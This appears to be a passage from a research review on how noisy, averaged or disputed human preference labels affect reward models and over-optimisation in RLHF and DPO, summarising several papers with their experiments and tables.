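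Real labelling errors are unevenly distributed. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The Google researchers tested a version of this by making errors more likely when two responses had similar gold scores. At the same overall error rate, the damage did not differ significantly from that of uniform flips, so AlpacaFarm's simple noise may not be badly misleading in this respect.

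A stronger KL penalty did not make up for the noise, and in some cases it lowered the win rate further. This suggests that a tighter constraint can't substitute for better labels. But Gao, Alon and Metzler compared finished policies and did not trace how quality changed during optimisation, so a low win rate could mean either that the policy's quality had peaked and then declined or that the policy had never learned much.

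*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracked the gold reward during training. Flipping or corrupting 15% of the labels lowered the gold reward for every algorithm tested, but the paper's own algorithm still limited over-optimisation. Over-optimisation can therefore depend on how the policy is trained as well as on how clean the labels are.

### Softening labels during training

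Developers can also reduce the effect of noisy labels without collecting more labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts from an example with three responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The data compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator picks C over A with a probability of 27%. If that happens, training on that single label pushes C's score above A's without limit, and a policy that maximises the score always writes C, even though its true reward is 0.

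Asking five people to compare A and C would lower the probability that C wins the vote to 12%. Using the mean label would also usually keep the gap finite. But whenever C won the vote, it would still rank first, and with a small β the policy would nearly always produce it.

The method of Zhu and colleagues changes the labels as training proceeds. After each pass through the data, every label y moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

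new y = (1 − λ)·y + λ·σ(r(A) − r(B)).

λ sets how quickly labels change. Frequent comparisons move the scores quickly, before the labels have changed much, so the model learns the gap between A and B. A rare comparison barely moves the scores, and its label drifts towards the model's prediction before it can distort them. In the example, A's score rises to about 0.5 and B's falls to about −0.5, while C's stays near its starting value of 0. A therefore ranks first even if C won the single comparison.

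The timing matters because the model would lose the preference entirely if training ran forever. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the process has only one resting point, where the label is one half and the gap is zero.

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter model served as the true reward, and they drew labels at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss with smoothed labels kept falling. When they trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, the true reward declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the one trained on smoothed labels.

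This is stronger evidence that softer labels can delay over-optimisation than accuracy figures are. However, the labels came from a reward model, and the soft values were the trained model's own predictions, not proportions of human judgements. Smoothing pulls an unusual label towards the model's existing prediction, whether the label is a mistake or a correct judgement of a rare case. Five fresh judgements would add new information about that case. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to the variance of preference data, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

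### Three reviewers compared with one

The closest test with human evaluators comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of chat models that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged which response was more engaging in each of a sample of pairs from user traffic. The researchers made three training sets from these judgements: one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with all three labels for every pair, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair.

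They trained two types of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both responses and picks one. The table gives their accuracy on held-out pairs, measured either against one random label or on unanimous pairs only.

| Training labels | Pointwise, random label | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, random label | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
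|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training on all three labels is equivalent to training on their mean. On unanimous test pairs, this was about 0.4 percentage points less accurate than training on one random label. Accuracy against random labels was lower for one type of model and higher for the other. Tripling the number of judgements brought no clear improvement in accuracy, apparently because the reward models could average out much of the noise across different pairs, as the previous section's theory would predict.

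The extra judgements were more useful for testing. Training appeared to improve the pointwise model by at most 1.2 points when tested against single labels, but by about four points on unanimous pairs. A randomly chosen label on a disputed pair is close to a coin toss, so testing against such labels hides real progress. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

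They did not optimise a separate policy against each of these reward models, so the comparison cannot show which one would resist over-optimisation longest. They did encounter over-optimisation in production. The reward model scored version 12 of the chat model above its predecessor in 70.7% of cases on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a test with real users, conversation depth fell by 2.9% on the company's measure, and the share of people engaging hardly changed. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

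### Accuracy and the training signal

The equal accuracies in Meta's comparison do not settle whether cleaner labels reduce over-optimisation, because a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with story-writing models, the judges with higher test accuracy usually trained worse policies. The researchers also tested a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge before and after training, which raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge reached a higher peak gold rating, 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the original judge stood at 542.

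Accuracy can mislead because it counts all errors equally. In DPO, pairs push the policy in different directions and by different amounts, so it matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure it. Their comparison between reasoning and direct judges is also somewhat uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference in peak rating excluded zero in only five of the eight settings.

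Taking the majority of 5 or 16 verdicts from the same reasoning judge, a kind of averaging, raised its test accuracy modestly. Majority verdicts require more computation, so the researchers used one verdict for each order of the two stories when training policies. The effect of majority verdicts on over-optimisation therefore remains unknown.

Better test sets can partly narrow the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) held the number of test comparisons fixed and varied how many responses they covered for each prompt. With more responses per prompt, accuracy better predicted the results of best-of-n sampling, but the benefit diminished quickly when the total number of comparisons was small. Adding responses had no significant advantage for PPO.

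### How far noisy data can support optimisation

If label noise effectively reduces the amount of data, it should also reduce how far a policy can safely move. Aouad and colleagues put the useful KL budget at roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Their upper limit on the gain depends only on how many responses the comparisons cover, so it is the same for clean and noisy labels. Noise affects how close a policy can get to that limit.

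Their proof for noisy labels shows why one label per pair can be enough. They construct a dataset of M comparisons in which each of about √(2M) responses is compared once with every other, and they score each response by the fraction of comparisons it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, there are 774 responses, and the standard deviation of a response's win rate due to chance is less than two percentage points, because the noise averages out across the other responses instead of across evaluators. Real preference data are much sparser, so a reward model has to average out the noise by generalising between similar responses.

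Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They kept the initial models, pairs and test responses the same. The peak gold reward still grew roughly with √(ln M), but for the smallest proxy that curve explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 99.2% with clean labels. They suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the errors average out and the pattern becomes clear.

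The logarithm also gives a rough estimate of what could be gained from cleaner labels. By the earlier calculation, removing a 25% rate of flipped labels is worth as much as having 4 to 17 times as many labels, depending on how far evaluators agree. That would raise the safe KL budget by 1.4 to 2.8 nats. In AlpacaFarm, the best n was around 16, so clean labels might have supported an n of roughly 70 to 290. This would be a useful gain, but over-optimisation would still set in at a higher n.

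### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only the number of evaluators per pair and measure how the true reward changes with KL divergence. Dubois and colleagues varied the flip rate, Aouad and colleagues compared noisy labels with perfect ones, and Nie and colleagues varied the number of human labels but measured only the reward model's accuracy. The claim that training on the mean of several evaluators delays over-optimisation is therefore an inference from these results.

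*RE-PO* (2025) trained policies on conflicting human labels from MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. It gave less weight to annotators it estimated to be unreliable. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%. These results do not show whether the policies would have declined under further optimisation.

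The training data for a direct test already exist. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs, each with two judgements from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. ResponseRank's experiments pick one of the four at random to imitate the usual way of collecting labels. Researchers could train one reward model on these single labels and another on the mean of all four, then optimise the same policy against each. They would need fresh human judgements at many points during optimisation to measure the true reward. A cheaper version could draw one, three or five labels per pair from a gold model's probabilities, although these simulated evaluators would share no biases beyond the gold model's.

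## How models trained on averaged judgements behave

There is more evidence on how the finished models behave than on how over-optimisation develops. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained language models on the same human ratings combined in five different ways. Models trained on averaged ratings became considerably less toxic than models trained on one person's rating per response, although averaging may not be the only reason.

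### Five ways of combining the same ratings

The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A 7-billion-parameter chat model without safety filtering wrote the responses to prompts about gender. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each of the 1,761 responses had at least two raters, with an average of 3.1. Raters of the same response gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases.

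DPO needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt, so Ali and colleagues accepted the response that participants had rated better on the quality in question and rejected the other. They combined the ratings in different ways and trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each resulting dataset. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in toxicity score from the original models, pooled over all seven.

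| Rule | Ratings used to form the training pairs | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Mean | The average, rounded to the nearest scale point | −0.229 |
| Majority | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater | A single person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

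The mean lowered toxicity 57% more than one rater's judgement did, and 45% more than the majority.

All five rules lowered toxicity. In pairwise tests, keeping all ratings did significantly better than the consensus-based rules and the single rating, and about as well as the mean. Ali and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about whether the mean did better than a single rating, but the difference was 0.083. In another of their experiments, a toxicity difference of 0.084 between two DPO-trained models had a p-value of 0.022, and a difference of 0.013, the same as between the mean and all ratings, had a p-value of 0.743. If the uncertainty was similar here, the mean's advantage over a single rating is probably real, while the mean and all ratings are indistinguishable.

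### Why the mean and all ratings come out close

For a fixed pair of responses, training on every label separately is the same as training on the mean label. The equivalence is not exact in this experiment, because the researchers averaged the ratings of each response and then recorded only which response had the higher average, so even a small difference counted as a clear win.

Still, the two rules should usually push the model in the same direction. Suppose response A is one point less toxic than B, and ratings scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 1. If one person rates each response, B looks less toxic 24% of the time. If three people rate each response and the researchers average the ratings, this falls to 11%, ignoring rounding. If they keep the ratings separate, about 24% of the individual comparisons still rank B as less toxic, but the other 76% outweigh them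 during training.

The weak result for majority voting may be due to ties. When two raters disagree, or three raters choose three different points on the scale, no rating is the most common, so the rule picks one at random. The majority label is then just one rater's label, which would explain why the two rules differ by only 0.012. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of evaluators vote between two options.

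### Other differences between the training sets

Training on the mean used 5,475 toxicity ratings, while training on one rating per response used 1,761. The mean's advantage therefore shows that extra ratings of the same responses helped, but not that they were the best use of the money. Researchers could have spent the same budget on single ratings for about three times as many responses, and the theory and experiments on labelling budgets suggest that this would often have worked better.

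Keeping all ratings may also produce more training pairs. If training makes one pass through the data, more pairs mean more updates, which could lower toxicity further even if the labels are no better. The paper does not report how many pairs each rule produced, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The consensus set was probably tiny. If raters agreed on 14.7% of the 1,761 responses, about 260 remained. A training pair needs two such responses, so if agreement on one response were independent of agreement on another, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. The small change of −0.039 may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than any harm from removing disagreement.

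Rounding puts the mean at a disadvantage because averages of 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3, so the rule treats two noticeably different responses as equal. Training on unrounded means might have closed the remaining gap with training on all ratings, or even reversed it.

A similar loss of detail could explain the results on rating scales. When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to three levels, toxicity fell by 0.225 instead of 0.242. With two levels and neutral ratings removed, it fell by 0.198. A coarser scale turns some differences into ties and so probably leaves fewer usable pairs. The advantage of five levels over two was significant (p = 0.0141). They report almost the same p-value, 0.0140, for the much smaller advantage over three levels, which they call marginal, so the second figure may be a misprint. The participants used only the five-point scale and might have answered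 differently if offered two options.

### How much the toxicity scores show

GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time, but the experts checked only 50 responses. The comparison of the five rules measured only toxicity, which a model can reduce by giving bland or evasive answers. The researchers also tested general knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy across the seven models rose by 0.1 percentage points with all ratings and fell by 0.3 with the mean, 0.6 with one rater, 1.0 with the majority and 1.1 with full consensus. These changes are small and vary between models, so they mainly suggest that the larger reductions in toxicity did not come with a loss of knowledge.

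The choice of scorer matters even more for the demographic results. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of giving a higher helpfulness rating than those aged 18 to 30.

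Some of these differences carried over to the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. More generous ratings from one group cannot alone explain these gaps, because adding a point to both responses leaves their order unchanged. The groups probably ranked some responses differently. GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may have been closer to one group's ranking than to the other's, so the scores do not show which group judges better.

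The members of each group also disagreed among themselves. On toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. How researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether women or men supplied them. Using the mean instead of one rater made a difference of 0.083.

None of this tests hard optimisation of a reward. DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs, and Ali and colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot show whether averaging delays the point at which quality starts to fall. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new responses during training, but only on the full set of ratings. When both methods trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and DPO lowered it by 0.159.

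### Using the vote as a weight

In the experiment with five rules, averaging helped decide which response was better, but the strength of the preference was then lost. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tests ways of keeping it. Under the ordinary loss, a soft label p sets the gap at which training stops. In the paper's alternative, p controls how strongly a pair pushes the model but does not set a stopping point.

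The method replaces the probability of the preferred response A with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p). For the rejected response B it swaps the weights. After taking logarithms, the difference between the two averages is

(2p − 1)·(ln π(A) − ln π(B)).

The same happens with the starting model's probabilities, so the loss becomes −ln σ((2p − 1)·h), where h is the gap in implicit reward between A and B. The push on h is then

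(2p − 1)·(1 − σ((2p − 1)·h)).

The table compares this push with the alternatives for a pair on which 80% of evaluators prefer A.

| Current gap h | Binary label | Label of 0.8, ordinary loss | Label of 0.8, geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 |

At the start of training, the two soft-label losses widen the gap equally strongly. The ordinary loss stops widening it at 1.39, but the geometric loss keeps widening it, and at a gap of 3 it pushes harder than the loss for a binary label. The geometric loss therefore does not train the model to reproduce an 80% vote. For an isolated pair, the gap can grow without limit, as it can with a binary label.

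Evenly split pairs have no effect on training, because 2p − 1 is zero. Under the ordinary loss, such a pair pulls the gap back towards zero whenever training on other pairs has opened it. The paper treats this pull as unnecessary when both responses are equally good. But Liu and colleagues found that adding ties made a reward model far less overconfident.

### Soft labels against binary labels

The researchers fine-tuned a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on between 27,000 and 93,000 pairs per dataset. The labels came from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from human votes. PaLM 2-L was given each pair in both orders, and its average probability of choosing a response became the soft label. The binary label recorded only which response had the higher probability. In the original public datasets, most soft labels were above 0.95, so the researchers created new pairs that were harder to separate.

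The table shows how often responses from the trained models beat responses from PaLM 2-L. The last row uses everyday plans again, after removing the pairs with the most confident labels.

| Task | Binary labels | Soft labels, ordinary loss | Soft labels, geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
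| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, fewer confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

The geometric loss did best on every task, beating binary labels by roughly two to three percentage points. On everyday plans, its win rate against GPT-4 was 72.4%, compared with 66.2% for binary labels. The improvements were statistically significant across the experiments as a whole.

The middle column weakens the case for averaging. The ordinary loss with soft labels is the most direct way to train DPO on mean judgements, and it did worse than binary labels on four of the five tasks. It fell furthest behind where many pairs were close, which is where soft labels add the most information. It won only 35.7% of the time against GPT-4 on everyday plans. With IPO, which aims for a fixed gap, the difference between soft and binary labels was usually smaller, and soft labels won on two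 of six datasets.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good responses. Averaged over several test sets, the model trained with the ordinary soft-label loss best predicted which of two plans the labeller would prefer, yet it wrote worse plans than the other two models. The researchers always took the most probable next word when generating text, so a model could reproduce the spread of preferences well and still have a mediocre response as its most likely output. They showed this in a simulation with 100 possible actions and training data clustered in two places. The ordinary soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately but left the most likely action in a region of low reward. Binary labels and the geometric loss both moved it to a region of high reward.

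The strength of training may also matter. Binary labels train the policy towards larger gaps than soft labels do, so they move it further from its starting model unless developers adjust β. The extra movement helps until the policy's performance peaks, after which soft labels could perform better. On everyday plans, the best β for binary labels was 0.1, the lowest value tested, which suggests that looser constraints were still helping.

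The paper's evidence on over-optimisation is limited. During training, the gap in implicit reward grew fastest with binary labels and more slowly with the geometric loss. The researchers interpret this as less over-optimisation, but they did not show that quality fell as the gap widened.

PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and also judged the win rates, so the results partly measure how well each method learned that model's preferences. Its probabilities lacked the random variation of a five-person vote, and the binary labels always matched the side it favoured. With human panels, a binary label would sometimes record the wrong side, which would make averaging more valuable. The researchers leave testing with human majority votes to future work.

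### Keeping only what evaluators agree on

The opposite strategy is to discard disputed examples. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another language model, Qwen3-8B, scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 points from each score. If the three scores did not vary too much, the researchers kept the response as desirable when all were at least 7 and as undesirable when all were at most 4.

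Of the 54,236 responses, 1,871 (3.45%) passed. Yao and colleagues trained the Mistral model on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. GPT-4o then compared this model with one trained on 10,000 public preference pairs, using 129 new prompts. It preferred the model trained on the filtered data for 50.4% of the prompts and the other model for 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results.

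These figures alone do not show that agreement was responsible, because the two models also differed in their training method and in who wrote the responses. The researchers' other KTO runs are more informative. The table gives their scores on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations that GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 7.41 |
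| Random selection | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| Three evaluators agree, no flaw check | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three evaluators agree, with flaw check | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Selecting examples by agreement between the three evaluators raised the score by only 0.14 over random selection, and the model still did worse than before training. The flaw check added another 0.26, so most of the reported gain did not come from agreement itself. It is unclear why the check had such a large effect, since it removed just 172 examples and could change a score by at most 0.15 points.

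The full method slightly lowered the score of a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.85 to 7.80, and the other training methods lowered it further. The Mistral model's mathematics score also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations. They also warn that the evaluators can agree because they share a bias.

The agreement is also unusual because the three evaluators applied different criteria, so a unanimous verdict means that a response is good or bad by all of those criteria. Five people who answer the same question can disagree for reasons other than a difference in criteria. KTO accepts only the labels good and bad, so these runs do not show how the same data would have performed with the average score as a graded label.

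### A crowd of fifty

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment at Apple in which people supplied the labels. The researchers trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips, and the majority verdict, which could be a tie, became the label. After the first round of feedback, 173 usable pairs remained. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They then trained policies on each reward model and measured their performance on a scale where a policy trained on the simulator's own reward scores 1.

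| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Randomly selected pairs gave better results than high-agreement pairs on standing and walking, and the difference on running was within the variation between runs. Every set contained 100 pairs, so having less data cannot explain why filtering did not help. The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results in every task. This suggests that clear cases are useful, but that training a reward model also requires less obvious ones.

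Ties also seem to have helped. With the same first-round clips, policies trained on the crowd's majority labels outperformed those trained on tie-free labels computed from the simulator's true reward. On the walking task, the crowd-trained policies scored 0.87 and the others 0.69, even though the two sets of labels agreed on only 75% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's weaker preferences explain the advantage.

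Although agreement within the crowd rose from slight to moderate over ten rounds, the policies trained on human labels fell behind those trained on computed labels after the last round. On the standing task, they averaged 0.61 from then on, against 0.96 with computed labels. By then, the clips looked increasingly like the intended behaviour, and the crowd may no longer have noticed the differences that mattered.

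### What could reconcile the results

Averaging seems most useful when individual labels are noisy and the average corrects which response counts as better. The human toxicity ratings were noisy, whereas PaLM 2-L's labels had little random error to remove. Using the average to limit the gap between responses is a separate choice. In the PaLM experiments it usually made the responses worse, but this does not conflict with the benefit of correcting noisy labels.

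Whether filtering is practical depends on how many examples developers can spare. Yao and colleagues generated tens of thousands of responses and had models score them, so they could discard more than 96% and still have 1,871 left. Ali and colleagues started with fewer responses than Yao and colleagues had left after filtering. Even with plenty of data, filtering can remove moderate preferences that a reward model needs to learn, especially when evaluators disagree because of taste rather than error.

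Small panels add another difficulty, because their agreement is partly due to chance. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Five people chosen at random all agree only 8.8% of the time, so a developer who starts with 6,000 such pairs and keeps only the unanimous ones is left with about 530. Every remaining pair looks like a unanimous preference, and in about 12% of them all five people chose B. Training on the mean of all 6,000 pairs would teach the reward model that A is only slightly preferred.

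## Disagreement that reflects taste rather than error

Averaging works best when evaluators make independent errors about one right answer. If four people know the date of a battle and a fifth misremembers it, a larger panel would outweigh the mistake. But evaluators can also disagree because their tastes differ. If four people like short answers and a fifth likes long ones, nobody is wrong, and asking more people only gives a more exact estimate of the share who like short answers.

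*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. A panel's votes do not include the reasons for them, so a 4–1 split looks the same whether it reflects error or taste.

### Two populations with the same votes

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each person h a personal probability p_h of choosing response A. The share p that a panel estimates is the average of p_h over the population. The variance of one label from a randomly chosen person then has two parts:

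p(1 − p) = average of p_h(1 − p_h) + variance of p_h.

The first part comes from people's own inconsistency, and the second from stable differences between people.

Suppose p is 0.8. In one population, everybody leans towards A and chooses it 80% of the time. In another, 80% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The variance is 0.16 in both, but it comes entirely from individual inconsistency in the first population and from stable differences between people in the second. With one vote per person, the two populations produce identical data however many people vote. The data differ only when the same people judge the same pair again. People in the first population then repeat their choice 68% of the time, while people in the second always do.

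The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also repeated their choices 68% of the time. People with no stable differences between them could produce that rate, but only if they all tended to prefer the same options. The sample was small.

Stability is also an imperfect guide to error. An evaluator who can't read code may miss the same bug every time, and someone with a real but weak preference may change their answer.

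### What evaluators disagree about

The most detailed study of the question is *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose earlier releases gave only combined labels. In MultiPref, four evaluators compared each pair of responses and marked one as significantly better or slightly better, or called a tie. For about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five evaluators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

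A pair counted as divided if evaluators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

Those rates could occur without deep divisions. If 88% of people favoured the same response in every pair, four people chosen at random would still split on 40% of pairs. Pairs where at least two evaluators significantly preferred opposite responses are stronger evidence of deep divisions. These made up 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing.

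To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
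| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

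One question in MultiPref was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discussed style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, while the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software, and two responses interpreted the request in different but reasonable ways. In one, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

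Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. The last row of the table covers responses that contain mistakes. Some evaluators may have missed these mistakes and others may have noticed them but thought them unimportant, so even this row doesn't directly count evaluators' errors.

However, the 75% figure is an interpretation, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the evaluators for their reasons. They also classified only pairs on which evaluators disagreed. Many pairs of responses differ in length, and it is unclear whether such differences are any rarer where evaluators agree. No evaluator judged the same pair twice, so some of the disagreements that look like taste may be inconsistency.

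### What reward models learned from divided pairs

The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority label for each pair or on every evaluator's label separately. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
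|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators agreed on a preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most evaluators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly divided | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

Majority labels don't show how divided a vote was, but training on every label is equivalent to training on the mean. The predicted probability that a response is preferred should therefore approach the share of evaluators who chose it. For the preferred response in a pair, that share is at most 75% when four evaluators are divided and close to 100% when they agree. Yet the MultiPref model gave almost the same probability for divided pairs (66.3%) as for pairs with agreement (66.9%).

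The model trained on all the labels learned how often people disagree overall, but not which pairs would divide them. On MultiPref, its average confidence was 64.7%, and it picked the response that an individual evaluator preferred 64.8% of the time. The model trained on majority labels was overconfident, with an average confidence of 76.2% and an accuracy of 66.3%.

Both models were less confident about ties, so they had learned something about close comparisons. Responses that people call a tie tend to be similar, whereas a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer are plainly different. The models may have learned to detect how much two responses differed, but not that people wanted different things.

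Language models used as evaluators showed a similar pattern. One widely used judging prompt produced a clear winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

### Why the shares did not come through

Chance in the votes may be part of the explanation. If 80% of people prefer A, four evaluators will be unanimous 41% of the time and split the rest of the time. Two pairs with the same underlying share can therefore fall in different rows of the table, and no reward model could use the text to tell which pair belongs in which row.

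A second difficulty is generalisation. The test pairs were new, so the model had to predict from the text how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how hard this is by training two small language models to directly predict the share of people who would give each answer. On hate speech, the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of people's labels reached 0.55. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.003 and 0.020 for the two models. The best large language model they prompted reached 0.23.

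The two small models did not use the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can't be why they failed. With only a few votes per pair, the measured variance is noisy, which limits how high any correlation could be. More votes per pair would reduce this noise, and more pairs would help a model learn which differences divide people.

The form of the reward model could still contribute to the failure. If 75% of people prefer a to b and 75% prefer b to c, Bradley–Terry scores imply that 90% prefer a to c, even if the real figure is 60% because a and c differ in some divisive way. But HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so a flexible enough model could match every share in its training data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the hidden types of evaluator in a mixed population. That result doesn't explain the failure, since a model can reproduce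 the share on a pair without information about who holds which view.

A single gap also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict, since an even split gives a gap of zero in both cases.

### Scoring with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a variance σ². They treat one evaluator's reward for the response as a random draw from a normal distribution with those values. The difference between an evaluator's rewards for A and B then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

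σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

A person who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of evaluators who called the pair a tie.

The evaluator reports a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference for A if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference for A if it is above 1.5. The same cut-offs, with negative signs, apply to B. Training brings the predicted probabilities of these five labels close to their actual proportions among the evaluators' labels. The table shows two cases in which the means are equal.

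| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In the first case most people see no difference, while in the second nearly half have a strong preference, split equally between the two sides. A Bradley–Terry model would give a preference probability of 50% in both cases.

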